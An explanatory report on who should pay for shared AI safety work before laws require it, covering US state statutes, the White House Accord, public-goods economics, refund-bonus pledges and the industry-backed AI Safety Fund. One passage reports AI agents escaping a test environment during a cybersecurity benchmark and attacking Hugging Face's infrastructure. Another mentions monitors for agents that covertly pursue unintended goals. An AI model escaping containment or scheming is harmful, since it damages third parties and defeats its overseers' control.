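# Who should pay for shared AI safety work before governments require it: developers, philanthropy or public bodies

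## What shared safety groundwork is and which of it the law already requires

AI safety work is the research, testing and rule-writing that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of it protects a single company's product, but the rest is useful to all AI companies, regulators and the public. Much of this shared work has to be done before a government can require anything, because a legislature cannot order companies to run a test that nobody has written. Someone therefore has to pay for it before the law settles who should. The usual candidates are frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), philanthropic donors, and public bodies such as research agencies and government safety institutes. One argument against any private payment is that it lets governments put off a job that belongs to them.

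The Virology Capabilities Test is one example of this shared groundwork. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it to measure whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in virus lab work. Such help could speed up the development of a vaccine or a weapon. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material.

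Once the test existed, developers could use it without writing their own. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, an open-source model, scored at or below other open-source models but roughly level with human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed a different model, Beam, among the highest performers. Running the test does not use it up, so a regulator or a university could run it next. However, the two teams do not seem to have used quite the same questions. The Code World Model report counts 101 that need no images, while the Beam report describes a benchmark of 279 questions, 172 of them with images, which leaves 107. To keep scores comparable, someone has to keep the versions in order, and that costs money for as long as anyone uses the test.

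Shared groundwork means safety research, tests, standards and tools that any developer or regulator can use, made before a law requires them. A mandate is a binding legal duty on developers to do, allow or pay for safety work. A filter that stops one company's chatbot from answering questions about nerve agents is safety work but not shared groundwork, because the company keeps the filter to itself and gets much of the benefit through fewer scandals and lawsuits. If the company publishes a description detailed enough for a rival to rebuild the filter, that description is shared groundwork.

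### How well each kind fits the idea of a public good

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. It distinguishes these from club goods, such as satellite networks and academic journals, which many people can use at once but whose providers can restrict access. It argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit. This argument concerns AI safety as a whole, but some kinds of groundwork fit the definition of a public good better than others, which affects who can sensibly pay for them.

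Published alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, best fits the description of shared safety groundwork. Any number of engineers can read a paper, and its funder cannot stop a competitor from applying it. But a developer may decide not to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance what models can do, so sharing safety results conflicts with limiting the spread of risky capabilities. A developer can cite this conflict in good faith when it withholds a result, but it can also do so when the real reason is commercial, and outsiders will often be unable to tell which.

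The format for incident reports is close to a pure public good. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* directs a state office to set up a reporting channel that records four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same four items, and the overlap doesn't make the format any less useful to New York. The reports themselves are not close to a pure public good, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but the regular output is an anonymised annual summary, due from January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Incident reporting is limited less by money than by developers' willingness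 to disclose bad news about themselves.

An audit standard is a document that any auditor can follow without hindering another. An audit is an ordinary private service, because an hour an auditor spends on one developer is unavailable to the others. The Illinois statute relies heavily on standards. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry practice. Its audit provisions leave others to write the auditing standards.

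Evaluation methods fit the definition of a public good least well. A description of how to test a model can circulate freely, but the questions cannot, because a model that has met them in training may answer from memory. Whoever maintains a test therefore has a reason to restrict access, which makes it more like a club good. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On a companion test about human pathogens, Beam's developers reported that one percentage point separated the five leading models, so that test now barely distinguishes the strongest ones. A one-off grant can pay for a paper, but a set of tests needs new funding every year or two to stay useful.

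### Cost, choice and publication

Descriptions such as "industry-funded" tend to conflate who pays for the work, who chooses it, and who controls publication of the results. These can be different parties within a single arrangement. Under the Illinois statute, a large developer hires and pays its own auditor, but the statute specifies what the audit report must contain and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the findings. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

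Publicly funded safety work is not always shared either. A federal executive order of June 2026 makes several agencies, including the National Security Agency, responsible for benchmarks of AI hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The government pays, chooses the work and keeps the product. The benchmarks will be classified, so most developers and foreign regulators will never be able to use them. By the definition above, they are not shared groundwork, however good the tests are. For the virology test, by contrast, outside organisations chose the questions, and each developer decided which questions to run and published its own score.

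Separating who pays for safety work from who controls it narrows some disagreements about payment. Critics who fear that developers will shape the findings may accept developers paying, provided that somebody else chooses the questions and releases the answers. That arrangement will not satisfy critics who think that safety is a public duty, because their objection is about who pays.

### The state of mandates in early December 2026

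California's SB 53 is the only American state law on frontier models that has fully taken effect. It requires certain developers to disclose their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on January 1, 2027, follows California's law on most points but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Most of its law's duties, including the audits, begin on January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing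 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register, meet independence rules and file operating procedures that refer to applicable standards. No developer has to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), although a completed audit may help a company that is later sued. California is thus building the supply of audits before creating demand for them, and shared groundwork needs to happen in that order.

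The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models because its compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate their models and report serious incidents, among other duties. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

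On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced a plan, not yet law, to require frontier companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that the government had published no draft bill or start date and had not defined which companies the law would cover.

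The United States had no equivalent federal mandate. The June order that set up the classified benchmarks also invites companies to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days, and states that nothing in the programme is mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports nationwide, was still before Congress in late October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

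What the federal government did have was a set of promises. On September 29, 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* sets out its four voluntary commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
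- an internal team that oversees those controls and deals with problems
- an external party that independently assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor

The administration and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have their board committees meet by January 31. This schedule leaves little time to develop new audit methods, so the first auditors will probably use existing ones.

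The Accord touches on shared groundwork in one place, where the signatories commit to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could prove the most important part of the document if it works as permission for rivals to cooperate on safety, since plaintiffs have already brought an antitrust case over alleged coordination among AI companies. But the Accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. Six companies could each hire a different auditor with a different method, which would make their results hard to compare.

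### What the rules provide about money

New York comes closest to making developers pay for something shared. Its statute charges large frontier developers a pro rata share of the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article". This is a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry to fund a shared service, in this case the new oversight office. The money will support the incident-reporting channel and the annual summary, which other developers may learn from. It will not fund alignment research or new tests, and it will arrive only once the mandate takes effect. Illinois will also charge large developers a fee from January 2027, though the bill doesn't specify the amount, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each developer there pays separately for its own audits.

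Neither the Accord's four commitments nor its promise of meetings creates a pooled fund, meaning money from several payers spent by a body that no single payer controls. Australia's plan to draw on its AI Safety Institute implies public money for at least part of the technical work, but the government has not yet put that into a bill. The costs these instruments assign are mostly for compliance and supervision. By default, whoever volunteers before 2028 will pay for writing the methods that Illinois auditors will need that year.

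There is no reliable breakdown of AI safety spending by developers, philanthropy and public bodies, and the new laws are unlikely to produce one soon. New York's disclosure statement must give a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The required items do not include safety spending, although the oversight office may ask for more information.

Any total for spending on shared groundwork would also depend on debatable accounting choices. An engineer may harden a product and publish a general method in the same month, and someone would have to decide how much of the salary counts as shared groundwork. A developer could value in-kind contributions, such as computing credits, model access or the loan of staff, at what customers pay or at the much lower cost of supplying them. A foundation's grant to a testing organisation can be counted twice, once as the donor's spending and once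 as the recipient's. For now, the claim that shared groundwork is underfunded rests mainly on Blomquist and colleagues' argument from incentives, and a budget figure for one foundation or one government institute cannot substitute for a total.

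## Why each developer pays too little when it decides alone

An example with invented numbers makes the argument from incentives easier to judge. Suppose four frontier developers all benefit from the same body of safety research. If total spending on it is $G million, each developer gains $20√G million. The square root means that returns diminish. The first $25 million of spending is worth $100 million to each developer, but it takes another $75 million to add the next $100 million.

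A developer deciding alone weighs each extra $1 million it spends against its own return, which is 10/√G million dollars when total spending is G million dollars. That return falls to $1 million when the total reaches $100 million, so no developer has a reason to push the total higher. At that point, another $1 million would also be worth about $3 million to the other three developers combined, but the spender leaves this out of its decision because it receives none of it.

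If the four counted all their gains together, the return on the next million would be 40/√G, which falls to 1 at a total of 1,600. The group would do best by spending $1.6 billion, sixteen times what the four spend when each decides alone. Their combined gain after costs would rise from $700 million to $1.6 billion. The rule of adding up every beneficiary's gain before comparing the total with the cost comes from economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1954 paper shaped the modern theory of public goods.

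A promise among the four developers to split the $1.6 billion equally would not hold by itself. Each would pay $400 million and come out $400 million ahead. But any one of them would gain more by breaking the promise while the others kept it. It would still benefit from $1.2 billion of research, worth about $693 million to it, so it would save $400 million and lose about $107 million in benefits.

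Samuelson also warned that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much they want a shared good (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026, by the economist Alex Tabarrok). Suppose a fund asked the four developers what the research was worth to them, used their answers to choose the best total budget, and divided the bill among those that claimed a benefit. A developer that falsely claimed no benefit would shrink the programme to $900 million, but it would pay nothing and gain $600 million, compared with $400 million if it told the truth.

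Samuelson concluded that no decentralised pricing system could find the right amount of a public good, and many economists take this as a case for government. A government can force developers to pay, but this doesn't reveal how much the research is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that governments cannot observe preferences either.

The sixteenfold gap depends on the square-root formula. If each developer's gain were instead 100 times the natural logarithm of G, the four would still stop at $100 million, but the best total would be only $400 million. The example also makes the gap look smaller by ignoring rivalry and the public's benefit. Including the public's benefit would raise the best total. If helping competitors cut each developer's gain by a fifth, 20√G would become 16√G and the four would stop at $64 million.

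### When one developer has more at stake

Now suppose the stakes differ, so that developer A gains 20√G, B gains 16√G, C gains 12√G and D gains 8√G. Acting alone, they would fund $100 million, $64 million, $36 million and $16 million. If B has already put in its $64 million, A will add $36 million, because extra research is worth more to A than it costs until the total reaches $100 million. At that total, another $1 million returns only $0.8 million to B, so B would rather spend less. A replaces every dollar that B withdraws. In the end, A pays the whole $100 million and the others pay nothing.

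After costs, A is $100 million ahead and B is $160 million ahead, although A values the research more. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, derived the same pattern for two parties, where the one that values the good more pays for all of it. When the parties value it equally, the theory determines the total they pay but not how they split it. Four equal developers might pay $25 million each, or one might pay everything, and the theory gives no reason to expect the fairer result.

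Moving money among the payers does not necessarily increase total contributions. In the more general model in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), a small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves the total unchanged, but a larger transfer can change it by changing who contributes. In the same model, public spending can displace private contributions.

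Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) calls a group "privileged" if some member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, suggesting that a great power might establish and enforce AI safety standards that mainly serve its own interests but still benefit others. The four developers are a privileged group because A profits from paying alone. This guarantees some research, but A stops at $100 million, far short of the $784 million that would be best for the four together.

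Even A might not pay. If A could commit in advance to paying nothing, B would fund $64 million, and A would come out $160 million ahead instead of $100 million. Varian shows that being able to commit early worsens free-riding in this way when the parties' stakes are fairly similar. With the square-root gains used here, A prefers to hold back whenever B's stake is more than half its own. A's refusal has to be believable, because A would want to add to the total once B had paid. A closed annual budget or a public position that testing is the government's job might make it believable.

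### Few firms and private returns

The shortfall is smaller in a small group. If each developer's benefit grows with the square root of total spending, and all benefit equally, two developers deciding alone spend a quarter of the total that would be best for the group, four spend a sixteenth and ten spend a hundredth. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that when donors care only about the total supplied, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He took this as evidence against the model, because it doesn't fit even the broadest facts about real charity, and concluded that people must have other motives for giving. The White House Accord has six signatories, which is few enough for each to notice who paid, but enough for a large shortfall if they have no other motives for paying.

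Private returns can matter more than the number of developers. Suppose that each $1 million a developer spends on shared research also brings it $0.5 million that its rivals don't get, through a better reputation or lower legal liability. This halves the net cost of the research to the developer, and the four equal developers would spend $400 million. If the private return were $0.75 million, they would spend the full $1.6 billion. But part of that return may come at a rival's expense, in which case the group gains less than the spender does.

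These returns are also larger for some kinds of work than for others. A developer can expect credit for launching a test, but much less for keeping its versions in order three years later. An audit may bring a developer legal benefits under California's new laws, which is a reason to buy one but not to help write the standard that all auditors use. Developers motivated by reputation and liability will therefore probably underfund the least visible groundwork.

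### One best effort or the weakest participant

So far the model has added up everyone's spending. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered goods that don't work this way. Everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution if the good is weakest-link, and on the largest if it is best-shot. He found that underprovision tends to be much milder for weakest-link goods than when contributions add up, and worse for best-shot goods.

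Suppose each of the four equal developers must secure its own models, and each gains 20√m, where m is the smallest amount that any of them spends (both in millions of dollars). If three spend $100 million each, the fourth has no reason to spend less, because cutting back to $64 million would save it $36 million but cost it $40 million in lost protection. Spending $100 million each is also the best result for the group. The danger is that all four settle at a lower level, because if one spends only $25 million, extra spending by the others adds no protection. With unequal stakes, D would stop at $16 million and keep everyone at that level unless the others paid it to spend more.

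With a best-shot good, one developer's success serves everyone, so each would rather another went first. Suppose a breakthrough costs $100 million and is worth $200 million to every developer. The developer that funds it gains $100 million, while each of the others gains $200 million. Two that start at once may also duplicate the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants who moved in sequence. The results strongly supported the predictions, although people free-ride much less overall than traditional theory predicts.

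One party may pay for a public good alone when the job has a fixed size and that party has an enormous stake in it. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods and explains that defence against a large asteroid is likely to be provided, since at least one country will find it worth paying for alone. Hirshleifer instead compares the amount supplied with the ideal amount. It is hard to think of a developer whose stake in an audit manual is comparable to that of a country in an asteroid's path.

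Wulfsohn treats the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI as a single-best-effort good, leaving aside any race between countries. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, in the same class. They treat basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good and shared assessment standards as a good that depends on total effort.

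How to classify standards is debatable. Barrett puts technical standards, such as those for cars and oil tankers, in a separate class of coordination goods, where the parties only have to do the same thing, and he sees no need for cost sharing there. An incident-report format fits this class well, since one state can copy another's at almost no cost. An audit standard or a new test fits only once it exists. Before that, someone has to write it and try it out on real systems, which is closer to a best-shot good.

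Open alignment research combines a steady flow of modest papers, which resembles the adding-up model, with rare breakthroughs, which are best-shot goods. Incident reports are partly a weakest-link good, because one developer's silence may hide the failure that the others most need to know about. By this reasoning, developers acting alone will have the most trouble paying for first versions, such as a new test, an untried audit method or an expensive attempt at a breakthrough.

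### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Developers could correct this underpayment by matching part of each other's spending. Varian studied two parties that each offer to cover a share of the other's contributions, and found that the only stable set of offers produces the efficient amount. If two of the equal developers each covered half of the other's spending, a developer that bought $1 million of research would pay only $0.5 million. The two would keep spending until their total reached $400 million, the best amount for the pair.

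Many first versions of shared safety work are all-or-nothing projects. Half a test suite, for example, may be of little use. Suppose a project costs $40 million and is worth $15 million to each of four developers. Together they value it at $60 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $25 million.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons for not contributing, using the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A resident may stay at home because he expects too few others to turn up, which would waste his work, or because he expects the others to finish the dike without him. An assurance contract, a pledge that the organiser collects only if enough others pledge too, removes the fear of waste. It removes the temptation to free-ride only if the project needs everyone's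 pledge, because the project then fails if any developer refuses.

Suppose each developer pledges $10 million on condition that all four do. If they all pledge, each gains $5 million. If any of them refuses, nobody pays. A developer that expects another to refuse sees no point in pledging, so even a small cost, such as a legal review, is a reason not to. The others may reason the same way, so the arrangement can fail simply because the developers expect it to.

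Tabarrok's remedy is a refund bonus. The organiser promises that if the project falls short, everyone who pledged will receive a payment, here $1 million. One developer's choice then looks like this, in millions of dollars:

| The developer's choice | At least one other refuses | All three others pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Pledges, no bonus | 0 | 5 |
| Pledges, with bonus | 1 | 5 |

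With the bonus, each developer does better by pledging than by refusing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, hence the name "dominant assurance contract". If all four developers pledge, the organiser pays no bonuses. The most it can lose in bonuses is $3 million, if exactly one developer refuses. A profit-seeking organiser could charge each developer almost $15 million, though Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards $10 million.

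*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* analyses a related scheme in which the bonus is proportional to the pledge. Its theory predicts that fundraising will succeed as long as the bonus pool does not exceed the project's net value, which would be $20 million for this project.

### How well the pledges work

The best laboratory evidence is less clear-cut than the table. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. Every project was worth funding, since the lowest combined value in any group was 469. If a project failed, the organiser always returned the pledges, and in some versions added a 20 percent bonus.

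Groups funded 43.5 percent of projects without a bonus, 60.5 percent with a bonus for pledges made at any time, and 67.0 percent with a bonus only for pledges in the first minute. The difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost less. Failed campaigns missed their target by an average of 86 without a bonus and 29 with the bonus available throughout.

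Campaigns failed for different reasons with and without a bonus. Without one, groups that started slowly seldom recovered, apparently because people assumed that others were free-riding. Cason and colleagues cite an analysis by Thöni and Volk in which 62 percent of contributors in public-goods experiments cooperate if others do. When the bonus ran for the full two minutes, students tended to wait, and some campaigns failed in a last-second rush to contribute. Even the most successful scheme left a third of worthwhile projects unfunded.

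The participants were students playing for about $26 each, including a $5 participation fee. A developer has more time and better advice, but also more to gain from bluffing. The experiment supports the idea that bonuses help people coordinate, but it is weak evidence about how a handful of rival companies would behave with tens of millions of dollars at stake.

Hidden valuations are probably the most serious obstacle. If D valued the $40 million project at $9 million instead of $15 million, the four developers would still value it at $54 million in total. But D would refuse to pledge $10 million if it expected the others to sign, because signing would leave it $1 million worse off. The project would then fail, and the organiser would owe $3 million in bonuses. Offering D a lower price would give the others a reason to claim that the project is worth only $9 million to them too.

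In Tabarrok's own analysis, when private valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a profit-maximising organiser facing a large group succeeds only half the time, even in his simplified case where the good costs nothing to produce. An organiser that wasn't seeking a profit could ask for less, but it would still have to guess the valuations. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that large sums are hard to raise because it is hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum. A contract among four or six developers requires fewer such guesses, but one wrong guess can make it fail.

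Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) concludes from an example much like the table that the public-good problem is "solved". That conclusion is too strong when the project can go ahead without a pledge from every developer. If three pledges of about $13.3 million were enough, each developer that paid would gain about $1.7 million, while the one that didn't would gain $15 million. In Tabarrok's model, the bonus still gets the project funded whenever the players settle on definite choices about whether to pledge, but each would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay.

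There is some evidence that a bonus also helps with this problem. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners of separate assets chose whether to sell. Several owners had to agree for a sale to go through, and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus met the threshold for a sale nearly twice as often as groups without one.

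A bonus can't sign up a company that doesn't exist yet, so a fifth developer that enters the market next year would get the finished test without having paid. The organiser could reserve the test for those who pledged, and Tabarrok shows that everyone in his basic model would then sign, whatever the threshold. Restricting access is feasible for test questions that have to stay secret anyway. But a test closed to newcomers and regulators is no longer shared groundwork, and an untested model from a newcomer could harm people who had no say in the contract. Charging late entrants the original price would keep the test open to those who can afford it.

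Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, creates a different risk. A conditional pledge is such an agreement, even when its purpose is harmless. Because of the existing antitrust case over AI coordination, a developer's lawyers may advise against signing before anyone has worked out the price. An outside organiser could collect each pledge separately and limit the contract to paying for a test, leaving out release dates, prices and what a developer must do if its model scores badly. That would probably lower the legal risk, but it would also exclude the commitments that some safety advocates most want from developers.

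## The case for developers paying

The moral argument for making developers pay, rather than donors or taxpayers, is that a company that creates a risk and earns money from it should pay to control it. Otherwise the cost falls on people who had no say in creating the risk and may gain nothing from it.

In a July 2026 accident, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed test environment where OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to benefit from the models, but Hugging Face had to deal with the attack.

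Environmental policymakers call this rule the polluter-pays principle. The economist Arthur Pigou supplied much of the theory in 1920, when he proposed taxing activities that impose costs on others. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that polluters bear the cost of pollution controls, partly because government subsidies for those controls would distort trade. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments from around the world agreed that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution.

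The OECD's recommendation covered controls that public authorities had already decided on. Once a government had specified how clean the water must be, the principle determined who would pay to clean it. Shared groundwork comes before any such decision, so the principle supports charging developers only once a mandate exists. A duty to pay earlier needs the further moral claim that a company shouldn't wait for an order before finding out how dangerous its product is. That claim is plausible, because a developer decides when to train and release a model and could wait until someone has written the tests, but it doesn't give anyone the power to collect the money.

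The principle does offer a way to divide the bill. Samuelson's difficulty was that people can understate how much they value a shared good. A charge for creating risk can instead be based on something easier to check, such as the computing power a developer uses or the revenue its models bring in, so a developer couldn't shrink its bill by claiming to have no interest in the research. Neither computing power nor revenue measures risk well, though, since a large model may be harmless and a small one may be good at designing viruses.

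Some developers have publicly accepted part of the moral argument. On December 4, 2026, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. The companies helped to write the principles, which hold that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports. This wording extends responsibility to deployers, the businesses that put models to use, without fixing anyone's share. It also covers harms rather than research budgets, so a company could accept it in full without contributing to shared safety tests.

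### What developers can supply

The practical argument for developers paying is that they already have most of what the work requires. Only a model's developer can let anyone test it before release. Developers also have the computing power for large-scale testing and employ many of the people who know how to do it.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's pay, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex models properly, according to industry insiders cited in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Those insiders have an interest in saying so, because a weak public tester strengthens the case for a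 private one, but the salary gap is real.

Developers can provide access, which may be worth more than money. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. A foundation could pay an evaluator's salary, but only the developer can grant that access. As Holland & Knight note, a developer can also take this step without coordinating with competitors.

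All of this supports in-kind contributions at least as strongly as cash. It doesn't show that developers should choose the research questions or control publication. A developer could give a university access to an unreleased model and computing time, then have no further say in the study.

Developers can also act before a legislature does, since a board can approve a research grant at its next meeting. The AI Safety Fund provides the best record of how they have done this.

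### The AI Safety Fund

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. That October, they and several donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund of more than $10 million that supports independent research, including standardised evaluations by outside testers. Its first administrator was the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation.

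The fund made its first grants in April 2024, six months after its launch, but its second round was slower. It called for proposals in late 2024, and the Forum publicly named the recipients in December 2025, though some may have received their money earlier. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, the fund's outside administrator, announced that it was closing. The Forum, an association of the paying companies, took over the management. No single company controls the money, but the four companies together now have more control over it than they did at the start.

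The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, an average of at least $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, received a grant to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting disguised dangerous proteins, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. The Forum chose these projects from more than 100 proposals. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but researchers could probably have used much more money.

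The fund also paid for work on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the developers of Code World Model and Beam both used. The Forum describes a version with 322 questions and says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. For the fund's other biological test, the consultancy Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts about dangerous bacteria. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that the prompts had not yet been released, pending a review of whether publishing them would be hazardous.

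These tests are good evidence in favor of developers paying. Although no law required any of it, SecureBio did the virology work with company money, the result went to regulators as well as to the companies, and rivals outside the original four could use it.

The Forum has paid for more expensive work outside the fund. With Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, it financed a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out a multi-step biological procedure. One group would have a leading AI model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national-security experts, rather than the companies, would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them.

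#### How large the contribution was

The fund is small by its members' standards. At Thomas's benchmark salary, $10 million would employ ten engineers for one year, or about three for the three years since the fund began. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending roughly $49 billion on research and development in 2024, a rate of more than $10 million every two hours.

That comparison has limits. Alphabet's figure covers everything from phones to self-driving cars, and OpenAI and Anthropic, then private companies, didn't publish full accounts. All four companies also employ their own safety researchers, some of whom publish, so the fund is only part of what they contributed to shared safety work. But it was the part they paid for together and gave to outsiders, and it was a tiny fraction of what they could afford.

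Philanthropic donors also contributed to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists four of them alongside the companies, without individual amounts: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. If the four companies had supplied an entire $10 million, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each. The donors' share lowers that average by an unknown amount.

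The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. It announced no new contributions with the plan, and no developer has promised to pay through the fund for the regular updates that tests need.

The developers made a real contribution, but it was far below what they could afford, and nobody has committed to renewing it. This is roughly what the theory of free-riding predicts. The fund can't prove the theory, because nobody knows how much spending would have been best, but it does show that developers' ability to pay immediately is a poor guide to how much they will pay.

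### A standards authority that lost its government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three largest contributors to the current debate, now have a more ambitious plan. It grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American standards body for the most capable models, with federal oversight and a board that would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

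Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers about them at first and later write its own secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for talent and computing power.

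His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a self-regulatory body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Thomas, who had proposed a similar structure for AI in April, says such bodies work because firms have to join, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct or veto what the body does. For FINRA, that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent members of FINRA's board also outnumber industry members 12 to 10.

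The idea briefly had official support. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing such a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the concept (Fortune, 2026). Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

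The federal version then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, but the companies went ahead without it. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), their working group had been meeting since July, and by mid-September Altman was arguing that the leading labs must create a standards body even if the government wouldn't back one. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

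According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies' provisionally named body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. They hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself, and its enforcement powers were unknown. As of early December 2026, no established news outlet had reported a launch.

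#### Who would pay the dues

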